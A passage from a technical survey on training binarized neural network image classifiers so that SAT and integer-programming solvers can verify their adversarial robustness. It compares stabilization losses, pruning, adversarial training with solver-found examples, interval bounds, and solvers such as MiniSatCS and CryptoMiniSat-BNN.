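| MNIST | Ternary + L1 | 96.0% → 95.2% | 8,000 → 11,000 | 20,000 → 33,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ternary | 84.1% → 83.2% | 34,000 → 19,000 | 116,000 → 58,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ternary + L1 | 83.7% → 82.9% | 34,000 → 12,000 | 115,000 → 33,000 |
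| MNIST with backgrounds | Ternary | 78.2% → 78.3% | 24,000 → 12,000 | 80,000 → 36,000 |
| MNIST with backgrounds | Ternary + L1 | 78.4% → 80.0% | 17,000 → 10,000 | 53,000 → 28,000 |

On average, about 40% of the neurons were stable, and solving became 3 to 6 times faster. The number of non-zero weights barely changed, so the smaller formulas must come mostly from fixed bits. The paper does not report what share of neurons is stable without the loss, so we cannot tell how much of the 40% is due to the loss.

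With the L1 penalty, the MNIST network's formula grew, and the number of images with a successful attack at ε = 5 rose from 13 to 43 out of 100. Solving still became faster, but part of that speedup may come from the extra attacks, because a solver can stop once it finds a misclassified image. The stabilization loss rewards fixed bits regardless of whether the remaining free bits can change the network's prediction.

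Successful attacks did not become more common within vulnerable images, though. For images with at least one attack, the network misclassified an average of 7% of the allowed inputs (after conversion to bits) without the loss and 5% with it, as estimated with an approximate solution counter.

Xiao and colleagues combined the loss with adversarial training and saw no comparable drop in robustness on MNIST. At ε = 0.1, their verifier proved 91.58% of images robust without the loss and 94.33% with it. The share of images for which the verifier found no attack barely changed, from 94.45% to 94.38%, so the gain came from fewer timeouts.

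The result on CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255 is less reassuring. The share of images proved robust rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but natural accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and PGD accuracy from 31.28% to 26.78%. The original network's true robustness is between 7.09% and 31.28%, so training with the loss may have lowered it.

### Stability without computing bounds

In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) train ReLU networks for stability without computing any bounds. For each training image, they search the box for a second image that makes the neurons behave as differently as possible. They penalize the difference, measured by the angle between the two vectors of sums in each hidden layer and by the change in the network's output. They give smaller layers more weight because strict constraints on large layers could limit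 what the network learns.

Comparing two images can mislabel an unstable neuron as stable, because the neuron may change only for a third image. Interval bounds can make the opposite error.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the stabilization loss on MNIST, training for ε = 0.3. These are the results for a network with about 170,000 parameters:

| ε tested | Stable neurons, stabilization loss | Stable neurons, consistency | Proved robust, stabilization loss | Proved robust, consistency |
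|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.9% | 86.6% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.2 | 20.5% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 91.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 53.9% | 3.9% | 47.4% |

The gap at ε = 0.3 probably overstates the advantage. Xiao and colleagues had proved 80.68% of images robust at that ε with a network of about the same size, using the stabilization loss, sparse weights and pruning. However, their network was less accurate, at 97.33% compared with 99.2% for Liu and colleagues' baseline.

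A high share of stable neurons also does not guarantee fast verification by itself. In a network with 1.9 million parameters, consistency training made 52.5% of the neurons stable at ε = 0.3, but the verifier still proved nothing within the limit of 120 seconds per image. Liu and colleagues did not test BNNs.

Another option is to leave the network unchanged and look for stable neurons during the search. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriStable, a verifier that guesses whether a ReLU neuron is active and then checks which others have become stable as a result. Together with parallel search and restarts, this let VeriStable solve 12 times as many problems as its predecessor. A SAT solver already does something similar on a BNN whenever it propagates a guess.

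### Removals that keep the function

A neuron that is constant for all inputs can be deleted permanently, unlike a stable neuron, which is constant only within the box around one image. The simplest cases follow directly from the constraint, since "at least b of n" is always true if b is 0 or less and always false if b is greater than n. After deleting such a neuron and adjusting the bounds in the next layer, one can check whether any neurons there have become constant too.

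If BinMask switches off every input of a neuron, the neuron's weighted sum is always zero, and Jia and Rinard's encoding reduces its output to the sign of the batch normalization constant. In a convolutional layer, an all-zero filter makes a whole channel constant.

This may happen fairly often in their small MNIST network without adversarial training, where the 16 filters of the first layer have only about 23 non-zero weights in total. If these weights were scattered at random, three or four filters would be empty, and each would produce 196 constant bits. Jia and Rinard do not report how many filters were actually empty.

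Deleting a constant channel from the network itself requires a different correction for filters that extend past the image edge than for those in the middle. These networks pad the border with zeros, so a channel that is always true inside the image still counts as false outside it. The SAT formula doesn't have this problem, because each filter position has its own constraint and can have its own bound.

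Two other removals do not change the network's output. The first deletes a neuron if no neuron in the next layer uses its output. The second deletes a whole layer if each of its neurons uses at most one input bit. Such neurons only copy the bit, negate it or output a constant, so the next layer can use the earlier bits directly, although it may have to count some of them more than once.

Inspecting the constraints misses some constant neurons, such as one that needs at least one of x and ¬x to be true. A solver can detect these by checking whether any input makes the neuron true and whether any makes it false. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) applies verification to pruning, though not specifically for BNNs.

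Training can also encourage the removal of whole groups of weights. Jia and Rinard (2023) put masks on the inputs of real-valued networks, so that switching off one input removes all its connections to a fully connected first layer. Switching off a pixel this way would also remove its Boolean variables from a robustness query. They used the method to select useful inputs and did not measure verification times.

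### Removals that change the function

Xiao and colleagues also removed the ReLU from neurons that were almost always active or almost always inactive on the training images. They replaced a neuron's output with zero if it was active for less than 10% of the images, and let its sum pass through unchanged if it was inactive for less than 10%. This reduced the average number of unstable neurons in an MNIST network from 503 to 278, while accuracy fell from 98.99% to 98.94%.

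A neuron whose output is constant on every training image may still change on an attacker's image, so a proof about the pruned network does not apply to the original. The pruned network is therefore the one to deploy. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) found that pruning made networks easier to analyse, but only for some combinations of pruning method and verifier.

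Removing a whole layer usually changes the function much more, so the rest of the network needs retraining. The closest evidence for BNNs comes from the traffic-sign networks of Postovan and Eraşcu. They trained versions with and without a fully connected layer between the convolutions and the output, and tested them on signs from three countries:

| Input size (pixels) | Neurons in the extra layer | Parameters | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
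|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,024 | 1,775,264 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 64 × 64 | None | 159,584 | 93.83% | 79.75% | 77.86% |
| 48 × 48 | 256 | 905,120 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 48 × 48 | None | 225,632 | 94.67% | 83.16% | 82.13% |

All of these networks were trained only on German signs. Leaving out the layer lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points on German test images, but by 4.6 to 8.4 points on Belgian signs. A layer that seems to add little on one test set may therefore matter more on another.

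An extra layer can also lower accuracy. In a different design for 30 × 30 images, accuracy after 30 epochs was 41.17% without the layer and 4.98% with a layer of 64 neurons. The layer needed 1,024 neurons to improve accuracy at 30 epochs, and that improvement was gone after 100 epochs.

Postovan and Eraşcu did not measure verification times for these variants, and the parameter counts are a poor guide to them. In the 64 × 64 network, leaving out the layer removes 91% of the parameters but only about 3% of the literals, because the convolutional layers have roughly 48 million literals. The solver would also have 1,024 fewer hidden neurons to handle, which might help more than the literal count suggests.

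The experiments of Jia and Rinard cannot show whether removing layers speeds up verification either, because their large networks have both more layers and more neurons per layer than their small ones. No published study appears to remove layers from a BNN and then measure how long a SAT solver takes. The case for removing layers is therefore based on the structure of the formula rather than on measurements.

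## Training for robustness that a solver can confirm

A quick answer from the solver is of little use if it is nearly always a counterexample. Jia and Rinard trained five CIFAR10 networks without adversarial examples, with test accuracies from 55% to 69%. The solver checked 40 images for each network and did not prove robustness for any of them, although ε was only 2/255 for the small networks.

Rounding the input gives CIFAR10 networks little protection. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) points out, for another kind of binary classifier, that a change that crosses no threshold has no effect, but that this gives no global guarantee. The black pixels of MNIST are far from the nearest threshold, whereas the colour values of a photograph can lie at any distance from one. CIFAR10 inputs are rounded in steps of about 16 levels out of 255. If the values are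 spread evenly, a change of up to two levels can push about a quarter of them across a threshold, and a change of up to eight levels can push nearly all of them across. Each value that crosses moves by a full step, so rounding can magnify an attack.

### Adversarial training with borrowed gradients

Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the training images. Adversarial training instead minimizes the average of the worst error within each image's box:

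minimize over the weights: average over images x of [ max over x′ in the box around x of error(x′) ].

Computing the inner maximum exactly is too expensive, so PGD estimates it. It usually starts at a random point in the box and repeats the step

x′ ← P(x′ + δ · sign(g)),

where g is the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, δ is the step size, and P moves the image back into the box. The error that PGD reaches is at most the true maximum. If the attack is weak, training can therefore drive this estimate down without making the network robust.

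The timing of the attack also matters in a BNN. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, called adversarial training of BNNs "somewhat of a balancing act". A strong attack can stop the network from learning the unmodified images if it starts too early, but if it starts too late, the latent weights have already moved away from zero and rarely change sign. Jia and Rinard increase ε steadily from zero to its full value over the first 100 of 200 epochs.

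PGD, like training, must use the straight-through estimator, so it follows the slope of a smoother function than the one the network computes. These poor gradients can cause an attack to miss a misclassified image that exists. Researchers call this gradient masking.

In MNIST experiments, Galloway and colleagues used a single gradient step at ε = 0.3 to attack networks that had no adversarial training. A BNN kept 78% accuracy, compared with 17% for a real-valued network. When they instead computed the altered images on a separate real-valued network, the BNN's accuracy was 39% and the real-valued network's was 73%. An attacker who could not see the BNN's weights did better than one who could, so much of its apparent robustness came from misleading gradients.

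Large class scores are one cause of vanishing gradients, because the error gradient depends on the difference between the correct answer and the probabilities that the network computes from its scores. With scores of 40 for the correct class and 0 for the only other class, the wrong class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which leaves almost no gradient. Dividing both scores by ten raises that probability to 1.8% without changing which class wins.

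Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, used this kind of rescaling to strengthen PGD. One of their CIFAR10 networks, with binary weights and activations, kept 78% accuracy under ordinary PGD at ε = 8/255, and 59% with 20 random restarts. The rescaled attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.02% or less.

Rescaling made little difference for adversarially trained networks. In one with binary weights, it lowered accuracy under attack only from 41.3% to 40.7%. But that network had real-valued activations, and no exact verifier checked how many adversarial examples both versions of the attack had missed.

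### Three rules for the gradient

Jia and Rinard changed the substitute for the derivative of the sign function. Let r be a neuron's normalized sum, q = sign(r) its output, and g_q the gradient with respect to q. They compared three rules for the gradient g_r that passes back through the neuron:

- Hard tanh, the usual rule: g_r = g_q if |r| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.
- Tanh: g_r = (1 − tanh² r) · g_q.
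- Adaptive: g_r = (1 − tanh²(αr)) · g_q, with one α for the whole network.

The table shows what share of the gradient gets through:

| r | Hard tanh | Tanh (α = 1) | α = 0.6 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.00002 |

Hard tanh blocks the signal when |r| is above 1. If the normalized sums followed a standard normal distribution, this would cut off 32% of the neurons in each layer. Only about a tenth of the paths through the large network's six hidden layers would then carry any signal back to the pixels. Tanh weakens the signal from such neurons but never blocks it. On a small network, using tanh in PGD raised the attack's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%.

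The adaptive rule assumes that a stronger attack indicates better gradients. At the start of each epoch, Jia and Rinard try seven values of α from 0.6 to 3.0 and choose the one that makes PGD succeed most often on 40 batches of training images. (The appendix could also mean that they measured success only in the first epoch.) They do not report which values they chose.

### Examples from the solver

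PGD can still miss attacks, whichever rule it uses. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) had already argued that adversarial training needs strong attacks and that the discrete structure of BNNs weakens gradient-based ones. Jia and Rinard therefore used their solver, MiniSatCS, during the last ten epochs of training the large networks. Whenever PGD finds no attack on a training image, the solver searches the same box. If it finds a misclassified image, the network trains on that image.

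Running the solver during training is practical only because the networks are already easy to verify. The finished large network takes about 0.18 seconds per image, including the time to write the formula. At that rate, running the solver on all 50,000 CIFAR10 training images in each of the ten epochs would take about 25 hours on one processor core. Without the penalty on cardinality bounds, the mean solve time was 206 seconds, and the same work would take more than three years.

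A SAT solver returns the first misclassified image it finds, which may not be the one with the largest error. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) says that counterexamples with the largest error are better in theory, but that few verifiers can compute them.

Jia and Rinard compared the methods on the large CIFAR10 network at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD accuracy | Verifiable accuracy |
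|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tanh | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Tanh | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Adaptive | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Adaptive + solver examples | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

Verifiable accuracy doubled from the first row to the last, while natural accuracy hardly changed. The starting point was very low, though. A network that gives the same answer for every image would have a verifiable accuracy of 10%, because CIFAR10 has ten equally common classes. By this measure, ordinary PGD training achieved almost nothing. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark of BNN robustness, also found that PGD training gave results similar to using no defence.

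The tanh rule gave slightly higher PGD accuracy than the adaptive rule, but the solver proved robustness for five percentage points more of the images with the adaptive rule. Choosing between the two by PGD accuracy would have meant picking the wrong one. The PGD figures are also hard to compare with each other because each attack used the same gradient rule as the training, so a low PGD accuracy can mean a stronger attack instead of a weaker network. Verifiable accuracy does not have this problem because the solver does not use gradients.

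The 2.5-point gain from solver examples is less certain than the overall improvement. Jia and Rinard trained each version only once, so some of the gain may be chance variation between training runs.

### Training for a larger ε

Robust training also makes verification faster. Jia and Rinard trained MNIST networks for ε = 0.1 and for ε = 0.3, then checked all 10,000 test images at both values with a limit of 120 seconds per image:

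| Network | ε in training | ε tested | PGD accuracy | Verifiable accuracy | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 0.1 | 93.47% | 89.29% | 0.0004 s |
| Small | 0.3 | 0.1 | 91.74% | 90.24% | 0.0004 s |
| Small | 0.1 | 0.3 | 70.68% | 25.45% | 0.0713 s |
| Small | 0.3 | 0.3 | 80.70% | 66.42% | 0.0006 s |
| Large | 0.1 | 0.3 | 86.98% | 40.14% | 0.1269 s |
| Large | 0.3 | 0.3 | 87.90% | 77.59% | 0.0039 s |

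At ε = 0.3, training for the larger value made solving about 120 times faster for the small network and 33 times faster for the large one. A single timeout accounts for 0.012 seconds of the small network's slower mean solving time, so it does not explain the difference. The effect was much weaker on CIFAR10, where networks trained for 8/255 were less than twice as fast to solve as those trained for 2/255 when both were tested at 8/255.

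Jia and Rinard offer two explanations, both conjectures. The first is that a robust network reacts less to changes in its input, which lets the solver learn simpler clauses about how the neurons are related. They did not examine the learned clauses to check this. The second is that stronger adversarial training usually makes the weights sparser.

The speedups do not correspond well to changes in sparsity. The share of zero weights rose from 90% to 94% in the small MNIST network but fell from 91% to 87% in the large one, where solving still became much faster. In the large CIFAR10 network, the share rose from 85% to 98%, but solving became only 1.6 times faster.

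The same experiment shows that PGD accuracy can be misleading. At ε = 0.3, the two large networks have PGD accuracies within one point of each other, but the solver proved 78% of the images robust for one and 40% for the other. At ε = 0.1, the small network trained for the larger ε has lower PGD accuracy but higher verifiable accuracy than the other small network. Jia and Rinard conclude that the adversarial training method can still be improved.

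### Training through bounds

Training can compute an upper limit on the error anywhere in the box instead of searching for the worst image. Interval bound propagation does this by passing the lowest and highest possible values through every layer, as in the search for stable neurons. An image is provably robust if the correct class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class. Because interval bounds overestimate the worst error, a low enough error under them proves robustness, which PGD can't do because it underestimates the worst error. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval bounds are at the core of all recent leading methods for training provably robust networks.

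*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) adapts interval bound propagation to networks with 8-bit weights and activations. Training rounds the bounds the same way the finished network rounds its values, and uses the straight-through estimator for the gradient. On MNIST, the network had 99.2% natural accuracy and 95.6% verifiable accuracy for changes of up to four grey levels.

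They also built a complete verifier that runs on graphics processors. It computes the interval bounds and, if these prove nothing, tries PGD. If PGD also fails, it splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half. This must end because an 8-bit image has only finitely many variants. But with a limit of 20 seconds per image, it left 3.5% of MNIST images and 18.5% of Fashion-MNIST images undecided at four grey levels. MiniSatCS reached an answer for every test image on the networks that Jia and Rinard trained and tested at the same ε.

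On CIFAR10, the method gave either accuracy or robustness. One setting reached 83.1% natural accuracy with no provable robustness, and another reached 30.0% natural and 22.4% verifiable accuracy at four levels. Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to values that hit the end of the 8-bit range when the network processes intervals, but not when it processes ordinary images. The gradient is zero at the end of the range, so training stalls.

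This problem could be worse in BNNs, because an unstable neuron's interval always covers its whole range, from 0 to 1, even if its sum can vary only slightly. The stabilization loss of Narodytska and colleagues propagates intervals through a BNN, but it rewards constant neurons rather than provably correct answers. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) derives interval bounds for spiking networks, whose neurons also output single bits. No published study appears to have trained a BNN with binary weights and activations so that interval bounds can prove its answers correct.

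In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) use a different method for 8-bit networks. During training, they search for the small weight changes that do the most damage, as a stand-in for rounding. Without this step, rounding can nearly eliminate provable robustness. When they converted one CIFAR10 network, trained with interval bounds but without regard to rounding, to 8 bits, its verifiable accuracy at ε = 8/255 fell from 35.13% to 1.12%.

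The table sets their 8-bit results on CIFAR10 beside the large BNN:

| Method | Bits | ε | Natural accuracy | Verifiable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard | 1 | 2/255 | 47.35% | 30.49% |
| Lechner and colleagues, as reproduced by Xu and Singh | 8 | 2/255 | 64.47% | 56.90% |
| Xu and Singh | 8 | 2/255 | 71.24% | 58.33% |
| Jia and Rinard | 1 | 8/255 | 35.00% | 22.55% |
| Lechner and colleagues, as reproduced by Xu and Singh | 8 | 8/255 | 32.57% | 20.75% |
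| Xu and Singh | 8 | 8/255 | 49.38% | 28.81% |

The 8-bit networks far outperform the BNN at 2/255, but at 8/255 the BNN slightly outperforms one of the two methods. The architectures differ, so the gaps do not measure the effect of the extra bits alone. The proofs also differ, because Xu and Singh used α,β-CROWN, which computes in floating point and is therefore vulnerable to rounding errors.

*Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats the choice of a BNN's weights as an optimization problem and requires the predicted class to stay the same for every allowed change to a training image. The paper notes that adding attacked images to the training set cannot ensure this. This method's guarantee covers only the training images, so a new image would still need its own check.

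*Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses heuristic solvers, including simulated annealing, to attack BNNs by finding images they misclassify. Its examples include MNIST digits reduced to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 black-and-white pixels. Such a search could supply training examples where PGD fails, but a failed search does not by itself prove that the image is robust.

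## How different solvers respond

Most of the solve times so far come from MiniSatCS, the solver that Jia and Rinard wrote for BNNs. A better solver and an easier formula both shorten these times, so separating the two effects requires running several solvers on the same networks.

### Counting inside the solver

MiniSatCS extends MiniSat, a small SAT solver that accepts only clauses. Jia and Rinard added constraints of the form "y is true exactly when at most b of these n literals are true". Negating the literals turns an "at least" neuron into this form. For example, at least 2 of x₀, ¬x₁ and x₂ are true exactly when at most 1 of ¬x₀, x₁ and ¬x₂ is true. One such constraint replaces the 1.2 million clauses that a neuron with 784 inputs and a bound of 392 would otherwise need.

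For each constraint, the solver keeps one counter of the literals known to be true and another of those known to be false. When a variable gets a value, the solver updates only the constraints that contain it, so it never has to reread a long list of literals. The counters allow four deductions:

- If b + 1 literals are true, y is false.
- If n − b literals are false, y is true.
- If y is true and b literals are true, all the others are false.
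- If y is false and n − b − 1 literals are false, all the others are true.

Here is a short trace for a neuron whose output y is true when at most 2 of l₁ to l₅ are true:

| Event | Known true | Known false | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver guesses that y is true | 0 | 0 | – |
| l₂ becomes true | 1 | 0 | – |
| l₄ becomes false | 1 | 1 | – |
| l₅ becomes true | 2 | 1 | l₁ and l₃ are false |

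Without the guess about y, the solver could not deduce anything from the same three literals. It would need either a third true literal, which would make y false, or two more false literals besides l₄, for a total of three, which would make y true.

A sequential counter written as clauses leads to the same deductions about a single neuron as MiniSatCS, but through a chain of helper variables. MiniSatCS saves memory and work, and it never has to guess the value of a helper variable. However, a learned clause can use a helper variable to express a fact such as "at least 5 of the first 100 literals are true", which would take MiniSatCS a great many clauses. Only measurements can show which effect is larger.

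MiniSatCS also guesses true or false at random, whereas MiniSat normally reuses a variable's last value. Jia and Rinard chose random guessing because it was faster on BNNs, but they don't say whether their MiniSat baseline used it too. Part of MiniSatCS's advantage in the comparisons may therefore come from this setting rather than from the counters.

### The same networks in four solvers

Jia and Rinard compared MiniSatCS with three other solvers. MiniSat received the neurons encoded as sequential counters. Z3, a general-purpose solver, translates counts into sorting circuits as needed. RoundingSat works directly with inequalities that have whole-number coefficients on the bits. The table gives mean solve times in seconds for 40 test images, with a limit of one hour per image. "Adversarial" marks the networks that were trained adversarially.

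| Network | MiniSatCS | MiniSat | Z3 | RoundingSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST small, BinMask | 0.002 | 2.249 | 0.089 | 0.048 |
| MNIST large, BinMask + CBD | 0.664 | 225.9 | 146.6 | 33.9 |
| MNIST large, ternary + CBD, adversarial | 0.034 | 173.9 | 2.093 | 2.941 |
| MNIST large, BinMask + CBD, adversarial | 0.005 | 0.242 | 0.530 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR10 small, ternary | 0.267 | 327.3 | 411.6 | 0.361 |
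| CIFAR10 small, BinMask | 0.003 | 3.981 | 0.590 | 0.081 |
| CIFAR10 large, BinMask + CBD | 1.415 | 168.1 | 3,515 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR10 large, BinMask + CBD, adversarial | 0.009 | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.218 |

MiniSatCS was the fastest solver on every network, by factors ranging from 1.35 to about 5,100. On the large MNIST network without adversarial training, it was 340 times faster than MiniSat, 220 times faster than Z3 and 51 times faster than RoundingSat. None of the other three was consistently second.

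MiniSat did worst relative to MiniSatCS on the ternary network with CBD. That network's largest cardinality bound is 73, so some of its neurons need long counters. On the two adversarially trained networks with BinMask and CBD, whose bounds are all low, MiniSat was only 25 to 50 times slower than MiniSatCS.

A more compact encoding did not reliably help MiniSat. Cardinality networks, which are built from sorting circuits, need on the order of n·log²b helper variables instead of n·b. They cut the mean time from 0.060 to 0.034 seconds on a small MNIST network but raised it from 0.242 to 0.388 seconds on a large one. The reduction in variables almost disappears once training has lowered the bounds, since log²b is about 74 when b is 392 but 2.5 when b is 3.

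The effects of training and solver are easiest to separate on the small CIFAR10 networks. MiniSat took 327 seconds on average for the ternary network. Switching only the training method, to BinMask, made this 82 times faster, and switching only the solver, to MiniSatCS, made it about 1,200 times faster. Both changes together made it about 109,000 times faster, close to the product of the two separate speedups. Measured by median time, the speedup was 14 times from training and about 8,300 times from the solver. The BinMask network was also slightly more accurate, so the speedup did not come from a loss of accuracy. Neither network was provably robust, so the speedups may be different when the solver has to prove robustness.

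The other solvers gained from BinMask too, though by very different amounts. Z3 became about 700 times faster, and RoundingSat 4.5 times.

On the large CIFAR10 network with adversarial training, low cardinality bounds affected solving time more than the choice of solver did. With BinMask alone, MiniSat ran out of memory and Z3 reached the time limit on every image, while RoundingSat averaged 301 seconds and MiniSatCS 206. Adding CBD to the training brought the average for all four solvers below one second but lowered the network's accuracy from 53.91% to 38.75%.

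The benefits of training are therefore not specific to MiniSatCS. However, these comparisons used only networks that were already sparse, so they do not show how well a better solver could verify an ordinary dense network.

### Integer programming

An integer programming solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. If C is the number of true literals, a neuron that needs at least b of n becomes

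C ≥ b·y and C ≤ (b − 1) + (n − b + 1)·y.

For y = 1, the first inequality requires C ≥ b and the second adds no constraint. For y = 0, the second requires C ≤ b − 1. RoundingSat also takes its neurons in this form.

The solver begins with an easier problem, the relaxation, in which variables can take fractional values. If the relaxation does not settle the question, the solver picks a fractional variable, tries 0 and 1 separately, and repeats. A relaxation that allows many false solutions leads to a long search.

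The two constants multiplying y are b and n − b + 1, which add up to n + 1, so they grow with the number of non-zero weights. If a neuron needs 392 of its 784 literals and 391 are true, its output should be 0, but the relaxation allows any y up to 391/392, or about 0.997. For a neuron that needs 2 of 3 literals and has one true, the limit is 0.5. The relaxation is exact for a neuron that copies a single bit. Sparsity should therefore help these solvers even though they use no sequential counters.

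The 2020 experiments with CPLEX agree with this. CPLEX could not solve most queries for the ordinary networks, but Narodytska and colleagues found that sparse weights and stabilization mostly helped on all three datasets. The SAT solver Glucose was still faster and solved more queries. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, medium values of ε were hardest for CPLEX. Small and large values were probably easier because a small ε leaves few free bits and a large one allows many attacks. Glucose did not show this pattern.

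Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, improved the solving method without changing the training. They trained nine dense MNIST networks in the standard way, with two to four hidden layers and test errors between 2.3% and 7.5%. They replaced the separate programs that earlier work had solved for each of the nine wrong classes with a single program. They then went through the network layer by layer and fixed every neuron whose output could not change. Finally, they looked for combinations of values that a pair of neurons could never take, such as both being true, because interval bounds would miss them.

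The table shows the effect of the last two steps on 445 queries with a one-hour limit. Times and search node counts are geometric means, where search nodes are the subproblems the solver explores.

| | Combined program | With fixed neurons | With fixed neurons and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 212 s | 41 s | 26 s |
| Queries solved | 376 | 388 | 431 |
| Search nodes | 9,228 | 78 | 7 |

They also tried inequalities designed to describe each single neuron as tightly as possible, but the mean time rose to 259 seconds. This suggests that rewriting the constraint of a wide neuron is a poor substitute for making the neuron narrower or finding out how it relates to other neurons.

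The largest of the nine networks has hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, like the ordinary networks that both solvers had failed on in 2020. Kim and Luedtke could prove it robust up to an average ε of 3.88. But here ε limits the sum of all pixel changes, so 3.88 lets an attacker turn at most three black pixels completely white. For a smaller network with layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, they also tested the usual box, in which every pixel can change independently by up to ε. They could prove robustness there up to an average ε of 0.032, or about eight grey levels.

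Some dense networks can therefore be verified, but these queries often take minutes on networks that are small for image recognition. Kim and Luedtke did not test sparse networks or compare their method with a SAT solver. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) had earlier applied integer programming to MNIST networks and to a controller that helps aircraft avoid collisions.

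Some networks mix binarized layers with ordinary ones, which makes them hard to write as SAT formulas. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends the verifier Marabou to handle these networks. The method keeps the weighted sums as linear equations and, when necessary, splits a sign neuron into two cases, one for each output. A neuron needs no split if the bounds on its weighted sum already determine the sign, so training for stable neurons should help here as well.

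### Shorter clauses and checked proofs

In 2025, Yang and colleagues built constraints for BNN neurons into CryptoMiniSat, a more modern solver than MiniSat. The result, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, uses similar counters but learns shorter clauses from conflicts.

Suppose a neuron needs at least 2 of 6 literals, the solver has set its output y to false, and l₁ to l₄ have all become true. Any two of them are enough for a contradiction. MiniSatCS would still put all four into its conflict clause:

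(y ∨ ¬l₁ ∨ ¬l₂ ∨ ¬l₃ ∨ ¬l₄).

CryptoMiniSat-BNN uses only as many as it needs:

(y ∨ ¬l₁ ∨ ¬l₂).

The longer clause rules out one in 32 combinations of its five variables, while the shorter one rules out one in eight combinations of its three. A solver can also make deductions from the shorter clause sooner, because it has to assign fewer variables first.

Both solvers finished all 960 robustness queries. CryptoMiniSat-BNN was about twice as fast overall, and its slowest query took 75 seconds, compared with 309 seconds for MiniSatCS. The shorter clauses may account for only part of this difference, because the two solvers differ in many other ways.

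CryptoMiniSat-BNN can also write a proof when it finds that a formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose a neuron's output, x₄, is true exactly when at least 2 of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true, and the solver has already derived that x₄ is false. If it then assumes that x₃ is true, the other two literals must be false. The solver writes this in the proof as two clauses, (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) and (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), and identifies the neuron from which they follow. A separate program checks the first clause by assuming that x₁ and x₃ are both true. Two of the neuron's literals would then be true, so x₄ would have to be true, which contradicts the earlier result that it is false.

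Yang and colleagues formally verified this checking program down to its machine code, so it will not accept a wrong proof even if the solver has an error, though such an error can cause a proof to be rejected. The check does not cover the translation of the network into constraints, so a mistake there could still go unnoticed.

Of the 960 queries, 125 were unsatisfiable. The table compares CryptoMiniSat-BNN's results on these 125 with those of RoundingSat and CaDiCaL, a leading solver for ordinary clauses. Each solver had to write a proof and had 500 seconds per query.

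| | CaDiCaL | RoundingSat | CryptoMiniSat-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 77 | 123 | 125 |
| Solved and proof checked | 77 | 67 | 124 |

On queries that both solvers in each comparison solved, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was on average 26 times faster than CaDiCaL but only three times faster than RoundingSat. Its advantage over RoundingSat was larger in proof checking, because RoundingSat's checker failed to confirm 56 of the 123 proofs within the time limit.

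The checker exposed a bug in the solver's counting. When a neuron's output became false, the solver negated the neuron's literals to keep the constraint in "at least" form, but it did not update its record of which literals to count as true, so it could make wrong deductions. Yang and colleagues note that ordinary testing would have had difficulty finding this bug.

The 960 queries come from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019). According to the project's website, *NPAQ*, all weights are −1 or 1. Some of the networks had adversarial training, but the site describes no training for sparsity or low bounds. MiniSatCS and its successor can therefore handle dense networks that were not trained to be easy to verify.

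These networks are tiny, with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters, and classify MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. The largest robustness queries cover about 75 million images (the number of ways to choose five pixels out of 100), and a computer could test networks of this size on all of them.

No published study appears to have combined CryptoMiniSat-BNN with solver-friendly training. CryptoMiniSat-BNN's input format lists only the literals connected to each neuron, so sparse networks should need no special treatment. For networks that MiniSatCS already solves in milliseconds, the main benefit of using CryptoMiniSat-BNN would be checked proofs. Networks trained with a weaker penalty on cardinality bounds are more accurate but slower to verify, so a faster solver could be more useful for them.

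### Counting adversarial inputs

A robustness query gives the same result for a box with one misclassified image as for a box where a tenth of the images are misclassified. Counting the satisfying assignments distinguishes the two cases, but it is much harder than finding a single one.

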